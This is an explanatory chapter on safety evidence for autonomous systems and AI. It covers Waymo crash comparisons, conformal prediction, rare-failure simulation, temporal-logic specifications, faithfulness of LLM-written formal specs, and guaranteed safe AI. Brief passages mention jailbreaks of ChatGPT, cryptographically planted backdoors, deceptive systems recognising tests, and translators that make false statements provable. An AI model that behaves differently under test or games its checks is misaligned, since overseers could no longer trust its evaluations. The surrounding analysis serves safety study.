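The figures imply about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average between roughly 0.6 and 8.8. The true reduction might therefore be nearer 85% than 95%, but chance cannot plausibly explain the whole gap.

The comparison depends on a fair estimate of the human crash rate. Waymo starts from police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also adjusts for the 32% that people don't report to the police.

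Crash rates also depend on whether we count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, the rate is one crash per 200 miles, or one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles that crash, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile. Using the number of crashes per mile instead would make robotaxis look nearly twice as bad, because a police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average.

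Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent check with a different method in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read robotaxi companies' reports of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. The companies had to report even a scrape that a human driver would ignore, so the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the 736 crashes that remained after exclusions.

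Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against the robotaxis. The two methods have different weaknesses but agree, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on the streets where they operate.

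The estimates become much less certain when the crashes are divided into smaller groups. The cars had three crashes with cyclists, which gives a ratio of 1.19 with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so they could have been much safer or much more dangerous for cyclists. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% above the human rate, but that figure came from two crashes in about half a million miles. Waymo's later figures, from 21 million miles in Austin, put injury crashes 84% below the benchmark.

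The death rate also remains uncertain. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. Average human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a driver no safer than average would have a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo still combines deaths with serious injuries because it considers its mileage too small to judge deaths separately.

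The comparison also has limits that more miles won't remove. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The human average includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, so it is a modest standard for a machine. No other company publishes mileage in enough detail for such a study. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

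Crash rates omit bad driving that doesn't cause a crash. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must report.

### Conformal prediction

Failure rates describe a whole system, but the vehicle's software also needs a measure of how reliable each of the network's estimates is. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, uses past errors to put a margin around each new estimate. For example, it can put a margin around the network's estimate of the distance to a person who has just come into view.

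1. The developers collect n encounters that they did not use in training, say 999, and measure each person's true distance with a laser.
2. For each encounter they calculate a score, the estimated distance minus the true one. A positive score means that the person was closer than the network estimated.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate α, say 0.01, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. They take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is the 990th. Call it q, and suppose it is 0.4 m.
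4. In use, the software subtracts q from every new estimate. If the network estimates 2.3 m, the software treats the person as at least 1.9 m away, which leaves room for the 1.6 m stopping distance.

The guarantee is

P(true distance ≥ estimate − q) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the 999 old encounters and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at least a 990 in 1,000 chance of being no higher than the 990th old score. The proof does not depend on how the network works, but a poor network gets a large margin, which makes the vehicle stop far too early.

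The 99% coverage is an average over the sets of 999 encounters that the developers might have collected. For the set they have, the true coverage will usually lie between about 98.3% and 99.5%. The 99% is also an average over kinds of encounter. If 5% of people crouch and the rest stand, coverage of 84% for people crouching and 99.8% for people standing comes to 99% overall.

At 500 encounters a day, a 1% error rate means five people a day who are closer than the software assumes. Conformal prediction still needs large samples to achieve low error rates. Reducing the rate to one in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 calibration encounters, because with fewer, the position in step 3 would be past the end of the list.

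Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. During stocktaking, when 30% of the people in view are crouching, coverage falls from 0.99 to 0.70 × 0.998 + 0.30 × 0.84 ≈ 0.95, so errors become five times as common. The loss of coverage can't exceed the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. That distance is 0.25 here, so the general bound guarantees coverage of only 0.99 − 0.25 = 0.74.

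If the developers know how the mix has changed, they can reweight the old scores. Each crouching person now counts six times, because their share rose from 5% to 30%, and each standing person counts about 0.74 times. This restores the guarantee if the proportions are right and crouching people look as they did before. The result is less precise, because only about 50 of the 999 encounters involved crouching. Reweighting doesn't work if the lamps fail and the developers have no pictures of the warehouse in the dark.

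### Simulating rare failures

A simulator can run dangerous encounters safely, but repeating ordinary encounters is still an inefficient way to measure rare failures. Suppose the vehicle fails only when somebody in dark clothing crouches beside a shelf in dim light. This situation arises in one encounter in 10,000, and the vehicle then misses the person 5% of the time. The overall miss rate is 0.0001 × 0.05, or five in a million, so 10,000 ordinary simulated encounters would most likely contain no miss at all.

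Importance sampling makes the dangerous situation common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. With f(x) for how often situation x occurs in reality, g(x) for how often the simulator produces it, and N for the number of runs, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/N) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over all runs that failed.

If half of the 10,000 runs use the dangerous situation, the vehicle misses about 250 people. Each miss has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and 250 × 0.0002/10,000 gives five in a million again. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million runs to produce as many misses.

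Engineers who don't know which situations are dangerous can use splitting, which estimates the probability of a failure in stages. They might first estimate how often a vehicle comes within 1 m of a person, then restart the simulation many times from those moments to find how often it comes within 0.5 m, and continue until contact. If there are six stages and a run has a one in ten chance of passing each, the failure has a probability of one in a million, which a few thousand runs can estimate roughly.

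Both methods inherit the simulator's errors. If people in dark clothing crouch in dim light ten times as often as the engineers believed, the true miss rate is ten times their estimate. A situation that the simulator can't produce adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

Waymo's reconstructions of real crashes avoid some of this guesswork. The company simulated its software in fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about how the software handles situations in which people crash, but it reveals little about mistakes the software might make that people seldom do, since those would rarely appear in records of human crashes.

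### Certifying a language model by sampling

Sampling can also bound how often a language model gives dangerous answers, provided that the evaluators first define a probability distribution over conversations. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2026) introduces C3LLM, a method for multi-turn conversations. It builds a graph that links questions with similar meanings, then takes random walks through the graph to produce sequences of questions that resemble real conversations. The researchers put many of these sequences to a model, judge whether the answers are catastrophic, such as usable instructions for a weapon, and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophic answer. For the worst model, the lower end of the interval reached 70%.

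It is easier to show that a model is dangerous with a small sample than to show that it is safe. If 40 of 50 sampled conversations end in a catastrophic answer, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 66% to 90%, which is enough to reject the model. If none of the 50 do, the true rate could still be 5.8%, which is intolerable for a service with millions of users. The interval also holds only for the distribution of conversations that the researchers chose, and an attacker can search for the worst conversation instead of drawing one at random.

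Safety guarantees weaken over long conversations. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.99, whatever came before it, the guaranteed probability that all 50 turns of a conversation are safe is only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to tighten this bound by grouping similar conversation states and modelling how the margin of safety changes from turn to turn. In tests on six language models, observed safety was higher than the certified bounds. That is a useful check, but the bounds still depend on how accurately the changes in the margin are modelled.

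### When the software or the surroundings change

Trial results apply only to the software version that was tested. If the manufacturer updates the warehouse vehicle every month, each version has only about 15,000 encounters. Even if the vehicle misses nothing, 15,000 encounters support a miss rate of one in 5,000, not the one in 10,000 that the owner asked for. Ten vehicles with the same software could collect 30,000 encounters in six days, but their results can be combined only if their warehouses are similar enough.

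Alternatively, developers can argue that some of the old evidence still applies. They can run the new network on pictures from the old trial, and if it detects every person at least as early as the old network did, most of the evidence about detection still applies. This doesn't extend to the evidence about driving, because a vehicle that steers or brakes differently would have taken different pictures. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, on the grounds that dividing them would leave too few for a comparison. The pooled rate describes the service's history well, but a fault in the newest version would barely affect it at first.

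A software update meant to fix a fault also needs evidence that it works. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software by 17 November 2025 and said it believed the cars now performed better than human drivers in this situation. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made the changes.

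A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the repair was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that Waymo reports no citations since March. Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the repair, which shows that the repair did not eliminate the fault. This doesn't prove that the fault became more frequent, since that depends on how many stopped buses the cars met before and after.

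Changed surroundings can weaken evidence even when the software stays the same. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and slowed, but still drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo responded the same day by excluding times and places with a high risk of such floods. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. In another 2026 recall concerning construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on new software, according to NHTSA.

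A company that narrows its system's operating conditions can keep much of its old evidence, because it can recalculate the failure rate from the records of the conditions that remain. Widening the conditions is harder because the old records may not cover the new ones. For example, the cities in Waymo's comparison get little or no snow, so its 271 million miles provide almost no direct evidence about how often its cars would crash on a snow-covered street.

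## Writing the safety requirement in a form that can be checked

In a trial, an observer can see whether the warehouse vehicle stopped for somebody. To prove that it always stops, engineers must first write down what counts as stopping, whom the vehicle must stop for, how quickly and under which conditions. They usually start from the harm and work back to a property that rules it out.

### From hazard to formula

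The harm in this example is that the moving vehicle hits a person. Engineers can look for the conditions that lead to it by asking how each of the vehicle's actions could go wrong. A method called SHARD provides five guide words for this: omission, commission, early, late and value. A brake command may never come, come when nobody is there, come too early or too late, or be too weak. A stop when nobody is there could throw a pallet off the vehicle, so it needs a requirement of its own.

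The following property guards against a brake command that is missing, late or too weak: whenever a person is within distance d ahead of the vehicle, its speed reaches zero within 1.3 s and remains zero until the way is clear. The 1.3 s limit allows for the 0.3 s delay and the 1.0 s the brakes need to stop the vehicle from 2 m/s.

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how things change over time. In this notation, the requirement is

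G (near → F[0, 1.3] (stopped ∧ (stopped W clear)))

- "Near" means that a person is within d ahead, "stopped" that the speed is zero, and "clear" that nobody is within d ahead.
- → means "if … then", and ∧ means "and".
- G means "at every moment", and F[0, 1.3] means "at some moment within the next 1.3 s".
- "Stopped W clear" means that the vehicle stays stopped until the way is clear, or for ever if it never clears.

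Many textbooks use the operator U instead of W. U also requires the way to clear eventually, so a vehicle that waited for a person who never moved would violate the requirement.

Small changes to the formula alter its meaning. "Stopped" appears twice because "stopped W clear" is already true whenever the way is clear. Without the first "stopped", the vehicle would not have to stop for a person who ran across its path in half a second. The owner might prefer that, but the English sentence requires the vehicle to stop. Moving the time limit to the front, as in G[0, 1.3] (near → stopped), makes the rule apply only during the first 1.3 s of the vehicle's working life.

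Collisions don't appear in the formula, so somebody has to show that obeying it prevents them. For a person who stands still, d must exceed the stopping distance of 1.6 m. A person who walks towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s covers 1.95 m in the 1.3 s the vehicle takes to stop, so d must exceed 3.55 m. Even with d = 4 m, the vehicle can obey the formula and still hit somebody who steps out from behind a shelf 1 m ahead. The engineers might therefore add a speed limit of 1.4 m/s near the ends of shelves, where the stopping distance would be 0.42 + 0.49 = 0.91 m. The owner also needs to require that the vehicle deliver pallets, because a vehicle that never leaves its charging point meets all the other requirements.

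### Replacing vague words with numbers

*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) begins with 146 requirements in ordinary English for a robot that helps people get dressed. An earlier study had derived them from a hazard analysis. The paper rewrites them in the restricted English of FRET, a NASA tool that turns such sentences into temporal logic. A typical result is "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped". FRET also has fields for the operating mode in which a requirement applies, the condition that triggers it and the probability with which it must hold. *Safe-ROS* (2025) applies the same tool to a safety requirement for an autonomous robot, again with explicit timing.

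The original requirements contained words that no verifier can interpret. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another. "A high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. An expert suggested such values based on experience with laboratory dressing experiments. A probability of 0.9 allows the robot to miss one possible collision in ten. That may be far too many for a care home, but a reviewer can now see the figure and object to it.

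The team split requirements that contained several obligations and removed duplicates, which turned the 146 requirements into 117 distinct ones. The work took ten weeks and about ten hours of discussion with the expert about unclear wording.

FRET can also check whether any system could meet all of a set of requirements at once. For the warehouse vehicle, "stay stopped while a person is near" conflicts with "never block the fire exit" if somebody walks up while the vehicle is in front of the exit. Each requirement looks reasonable on its own, and the owner has to decide which takes priority.

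### Operating conditions as assumptions

The manufacturer promises that the vehicle will stop only under stated operating conditions. Engineers express such a promise in assume-guarantee form:

assumptions about the surroundings → guarantee about the vehicle

The assumptions might be a dry floor, a load of at most 500 kg, light of at least 200 lux, and people who walk no faster than 1.5 m/s. Choosing them well requires a model of the environment, but each should at least be measurable. A light meter can show whether an aisle has at least 200 lux, but two people may disagree about whether it has "good lighting".

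The same form lets separate teams work on separate parts. The camera team guarantees that, in at least 200 lux, the network reports any person within 4 m in at most 0.1 s. The brake team assumes that such a report arrives and guarantees that the vehicle stops within 1.2 s of it. Together these guarantees meet the 1.3 s requirement, and the brake team doesn't need to know how the network works. However, the combined guarantee is no stronger than the camera team's, which may rest on trials rather than proof.

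An implication is true whenever its assumption is false, so a vehicle that hits somebody in an aisle lit at 150 lux has not violated the requirement. The owner therefore needs another requirement for that case, such as stopping whenever a light sensor reads below 200 lux. An assumption can also be too strong. If the assumption is that nobody ever comes within 4 m of the vehicle, every vehicle meets the requirement, including one without brakes.

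### Why "person" and "harm" resist definition

The engineers still have to decide what "near" refers to. If it means that the network reports a person within 4 m, the software can evaluate it, but a vehicle can run over somebody the network missed and still meet the requirement. If it refers to actual people, the formula has the right meaning, but the software cannot directly check whether a person is there. A proof about actual people must then also assume that the network detects them.

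In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Fortune (2019), the car's radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact and first classified her as a vehicle. The software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and failed to predict her path correctly. Streetsblog (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A requirement to brake for detected pedestrians would not have helped, because the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

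Engineers can avoid part of this problem with an over-approximation. Instead of "person", they could write "any object more than 5 cm high that is not on the warehouse map". This covers people who stand, crouch or lie on the floor, without defining a person. The sensors must still detect the object, but they don't have to identify it. The requirement also covers fallen boxes, so the vehicle will make some unnecessary stops.

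"Harm" is at least as hard to define. A ban on collisions would still allow a vehicle to block a fire exit, drop its load on somebody's foot, or block an ambulance, as the Waymo car did in Austin. In practice, engineers list specific harms and write requirements for each, but no proof can show that the list is complete.

### Formal statements that differ from what people meant

A proof checker can't detect every mistake in this process. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post for the verification company Runtime Verification, identifies two gaps. The specification may not express what people wanted, and the formal model may not match the code. Both gaps matter more now that language models write specifications, formal models and proofs, sometimes for large pieces of software. Researchers use the term autoformalisation for machine translation of ordinary language or code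 into formal statements.

Much of the evidence about the specification gap comes from mathematics and from Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof). Lean also checks that a statement is well formed, but it can't compare the statement with the English original. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function f on a closed, bounded interval has a maximum. The correct translation requires one point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. Swapping the order gives "for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean accepts both versions as well formed, and both have valid proofs.

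In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether translators preserve mistakes. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that experts had marked as error-free, and had a language model alter each step to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute every translation. If the prover could prove the translation of a false step, the translator had corrected the mistake.

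One false step goes from 3ˣ = 5 to 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina, a model trained to translate into Lean, declared x to be a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so 3ˣ cannot equal 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, including the answer 51, so Lean can accept a proof of the false step. When Kimina received the original step with 45, it correctly declared x to be a real number.

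All four specialised translators made such corrections often. Goedel was the best of them at translating correct steps, but it also made the most corrections on the three hardest of the four problem collections. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made far fewer. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training a model to produce provable statements also teaches it to repair false ones. Their test can't find every bad translation, since a system that wrote "0 = 0" for every true step and "0 = 1" for every false one would get a perfect score.

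Feedback from the proof assistant can cause the same problem. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that helps students check their proofs. Experts judged that it mishandled 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student's slip led to multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the faithful translation as ill-formed, so the system revised the translation until Lean accepted it, which removed the student's mistake.

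Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the effect on 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10. An agent built on GPT-5.2 with search and Lean feedback produced translations that Lean accepted for 87.2% of the statements, but faithful ones for only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections that make up this difference. With Lean feedback alone, the number of GPT-5.2's translations that Lean accepted rose from 54 to 203 and the number of faithful ones from 45 to 127, so the number accepted by Lean but not counted as faithful grew from 9 to 76. Tolmach and Klaus cite an earlier version of the paper, which gave the agent's two rates as 89.5% and 60.5%.

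Newer models do much better on this test. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the statements that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejections and classified only 4 as real translation errors, although Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own translations. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations. The textbooks are also publicly available, so the models may have seen them in training. The result is encouraging for well-known mathematics, but it may not carry over to a company's own software, which has no textbook version to learn from.

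### Contracts for programs

For software, programmers write assume-guarantee requirements as contracts. A precondition describes the inputs a program may receive, and a postcondition describes what it must return. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mistakes a contract can contain, using a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. A precondition that requires every number to be larger than the one before it wrongly excludes lists with repeated numbers. A precondition that doesn't require the list to be sorted admits lists the program can't handle. A postcondition that requires only that the number be at the returned position is too weak. For the number 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it permits position 3 (counting from zero), although the correct answer is 1.

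Six models wrote contracts for 581 programming-contest problems in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Researchers converted the contracts into runnable checks and tested them with the contest's official cases and with inputs that competitors had written to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's contracts passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex's on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6's on 51.1%. Those of the three open-weight models passed on 21.5% to 25.5%. The faulty contracts omitted conditions on inputs, accepted wrong answers or rejected correct ones. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote faulty contracts even for problems it could solve. Of the 187 problems for which it wrote a faulty contract and comparable code was available, it had solved 153 correctly in Python.

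Whoever writes a contract should also avoid copying the program's faults into it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports experiments in which models wrote specifications after receiving a requirement together with incorrect code. They produced a well-formed specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs. When a specification would have let a verifier accept the faulty program, the reason was more often that it repeated the program's mistake than that it was too weak. It is safer to settle the specification before showing the model any code.

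### Models that differ from the code

Even a perfect specification is of little use if the proof is about a model that behaves differently from the code. A 2026 article published by SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, describes SysMoBench, which tests whether language models can write faithful models of real software. The language models receive the source code of eleven systems and describe each system in TLA+, a language for modelling systems in which many things happen at once. The testers record real runs of each system and split them into steps, each consisting of the state before, the action and the state after. They then check whether the TLA+ description permits each step.

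Leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance to the code and 41% on the properties that the descriptions should satisfy. The developers had noticed the problem when they asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep several computers in agreement. The result passed the syntax check and ran without trouble, but Claude had essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper.

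Claude Sonnet made more specific mistakes with ZooKeeper, a program whose servers elect a leader. When a server changes its vote, ZooKeeper replaces the old vote, but Sonnet's description kept both. The description also blocked messages from election rounds later than the server's own, whereas the real server updates its round number and then processes them. It therefore omitted states that ZooKeeper enters in every election. Omitting real states can hide a fault in them, whereas a proof about an over-approximation, which includes every real state and possibly others, still applies to the code.

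Agents that explore the code themselves can close much of this gap. Specula, an agent from the same team, gets full marks for both conformance and properties on the current tasks. However, these scores cover only the recorded steps. In one set of recordings, the system never used a particular kind of lock, so the test could not check that part of the description.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a model by fixed rules wherever possible. If engineers find a mistake in a rule, they can correct it for every program, and they can also prove the translator correct, as the developers of the CompCert compiler did for C. An easier check is differential testing, which runs the model and the program on the same inputs and compares the results. It finds many mistakes but can miss those that only rare inputs expose, such as the single input on which the three-line program fails in Java,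 so testers should add extreme values to the random ones.

### Testing the specification itself

A vacuity check detects requirements that are trivially true. Engineers can ask the verifier to prove a false statement, such as 0 = 1, from the assumptions. If the verifier succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other and any proof that relies on them is worthless. This check would expose Kimina's impossible assumption about 3ˣ. Engineers can also check whether a postcondition is true of every possible output and therefore rules none out.

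Few faulty contracts are completely empty, however. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 programs whose AI-written contracts Verus had accepted. Most of the contracts came from older models such as GPT-4o. Vacuity checks flagged 104 of them, while tests with correct and incorrect examples flagged 1,672. Only 42.3% passed both checks as well as a logical comparison with a reference contract. One contract, for a program that picks the shortest list from a collection, required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would have accepted the answer [9].

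To find such gaps, engineers can deliberately break a program and see whether the verifier still accepts it. If they halve the braking force in the vehicle's software and the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't constrain braking properly. They can also check whether the specification rejects examples of wrong results. When Agarwal and colleagues tested contracts only on inputs and outputs that the contracts should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex passed on 76.6% of problems. Adding examples that the contracts should reject lowered the pass rate to 57.8%.

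*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports a repair method based on such examples. Of 110 programs in the verification language Dafny, four had contracts with faults that ordinary tests had missed. The researchers added statements that the verifier should reject. Whenever the verifier accepted one, they sent the error back to Claude Opus 4.5, which eventually corrected all four contracts.

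Wang and colleagues altered 943 contracts in known ways to measure how much a set of examples can miss. Their tests detected 771 of the changes, including 334 of the 415 that weakened a postcondition and so could let a wrong program through. Some changes went undetected because every bad example also broke another condition. For instance, the tests could not detect the deletion of the condition N > 0 when all the invalid inputs also had a list of the wrong length. Each bad example should therefore break only one condition.

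Comparing a contract with a reference contract covers all inputs, but the reference may be wrong. Wang and colleagues selected 61 suspicious references for review, and 36 appeared to be defective. One contract for finding the smallest number in an array didn't require the result to be in the array. Contracts from five different models all included that condition, which helped the researchers find the omission.

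### What reviewers can check

People still have to decide whether a specification means what they want, and they find this difficult. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether temporal-logic rules would guarantee that a team won a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose the right answer out of three 45% of the time on average. They did worse when the rules permitted a loss, and they were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the symbols into English or drawing a decision tree did not help significantly. Experience helped somewhat, but Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, found that researchers who work with temporal logic make similar errors to learners.

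Language models can help reviewers check whether a formula matches the original requirement. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), the model explains which words of the requirement correspond to which part of the formula. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that translates each formula back into English and withholds the formula if a judging model finds that the English differs too much from the original. In one case, the system withheld a formula after the judge scored its time limits 40 out of 100.

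Judging models make mistakes too. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 faulty contracts that it had written itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that false alarms become a larger problem as translators improve. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of bad translations and 10% of good ones. If 30% of translations are bad, 79% of its rejections are correct. If 1% are bad, only 8% of its rejections are correct, and a reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may stop reading them carefully.

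The warehouse owner can help check the formula without reading it. The engineers can describe particular runs, ask the owner which are acceptable, and compare the answers with what the formula permits when d is 4 m.

| Run | Owner | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle stops 1.2 s after a person comes near and waits until the person leaves | Accepts | Permits |
| The vehicle stops after 1.2 s but drives on while the person is still near | Rejects | Forbids |
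| A person crosses in half a second, well ahead of the vehicle, which doesn't stop | Accepts | Forbids |
| A person steps out 1 m ahead, and the vehicle hits them before it stops after 1.3 s | Rejects | Permits |

The run where the person crosses quickly shows that the formula is stricter than the owner wants. The collision shows that it is too weak without the speed limit near shelves. Someone who doesn't know temporal logic could see both mistakes, but only because somebody thought to include those runs.

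## Modelling the environment in which the system will act

Engineers can prove some requirements for the warehouse vehicle using only its code and a description of its computer. One is "when the network reports a person within 4 m, the software sends a brake command within 0.1 s", which concerns only the software's outputs. "The moving vehicle never touches a person" concerns an outcome, and the same brake command can end in a safe stop or an injury, depending on the floor, the load and what the person does next. To prove this requirement, engineers also need a world model, an explicit mathematical description of how the environment behaves and responds to the system's actions.

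The gap between outputs and outcomes is wider for a chatbot. A program can check whether an answer contains a web address, but whether advice harms somebody depends on who reads it and what they do with it.

### The same vehicle in three worlds

Let u be the speed at which a person walks towards the vehicle. The vehicle takes t + v/a seconds to stop, and the person may keep walking all that time, so the vehicle needs a distance of

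D = vt + v²/(2a) + u(t + v/a).

The speed v is 2 m/s and the delay t is 0.3 s, as before.

| Assumed world | Braking | Time to stop | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, person standing still | 2 m/s² | 1.3 s | 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 m |
| Wet floor, person standing still | 1 m/s² | 2.3 s | 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 m |
| Wet floor, person approaching at 1.5 m/s | 1 m/s² | 2.3 s | 0.6 + 2.0 + 3.45 = 6.05 m |

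The calculations are all valid proofs about the same vehicle and differ only in their assumptions. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 1.6 m, but an owner whose staff mop the aisles during working hours needs nearly four times that distance.

The 4 m warning distance in the requirement is enough when a person is approaching on a dry floor, where the vehicle needs 3.55 m, but not on a wet one. The engineers could give the vehicle a camera that detects people further away, or they could slow it down. At 1.4 m/s on a wet floor, the vehicle would need 0.42 + 0.98 + 1.5 × 1.7 = 3.95 m. It would take 1.7 s to stop, so they would also have to relax the 1.3 s deadline.

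### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed applying this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general, including ones much more capable than a warehouse vehicle. The 17 authors include Jeannette Wing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier produces from a world model and a safety specification. The definition sets three conditions:

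- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier shows, in numbers or by proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.
- The world model covers every future effect of the system and its surroundings that matters to the specification, and over-approximates those effects where feasible.

The guarantee can be a proof that a violation never happens in the model, an upper limit on its probability, or an estimate of that limit that becomes exact with more computation.

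The AI can remain a black box. A planner that nobody understands could propose a route through the warehouse, and the verifier would check it against the world model before the vehicle moved. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this approach may be easier than understanding the planner, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. They accept that only experience can show whether the comparison holds in a given field.

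*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked, so a high grade is no evidence that anyone can build the component. Its grades for world models run from 0 to 5.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions are hidden in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it takes scientists' own models seriously |
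| 3 | Causal models that human experts have checked in full |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics soundly |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

Specifications range from level 0 to level 7. At level 1, human judges rate the system's behaviour by intuition. At level 3, people write formal requirements for a few easily expressed properties. Level 4 specifications use logic but rely on a neural network to recognise concepts such as "person". A level 7 specification would capture everything humans want in every context.

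Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Improvised tests are level 1, and automated searches for inputs that cause failures are levels 4 and 5. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered. Level 9 provides a sound limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee.

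The stopping-distance proof would reach level 10 as a verifier, since it fits on one line. Its specification is only level 3 because it covers a single kind of harm. Its world model is also level 3 at best, because the braking figure comes from measurements rather than from a proof about rubber and concrete.

### The argument that tests are not enough

Dalrymple and colleagues reject testing as the sole basis for approving dangerous systems. Testers can miss faults, and an attacker only has to be better than they are at finding bad inputs. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated over several months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone who tampers with a model can also use cryptography to plant a fault that is extremely hard to find without knowing the trigger.

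Test results also lose value if a deceptive system recognises the test, or if people adapt to the system. If drivers get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them, a million safe miles from before the change are weaker evidence of safety after it. A powerful AI system would itself create new situations, so distribution shift should be expected.

They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using explicit models, but it supports formal proof less strongly, since engineers achieved that improvement largely with calculations, safety margins and tests of materials.

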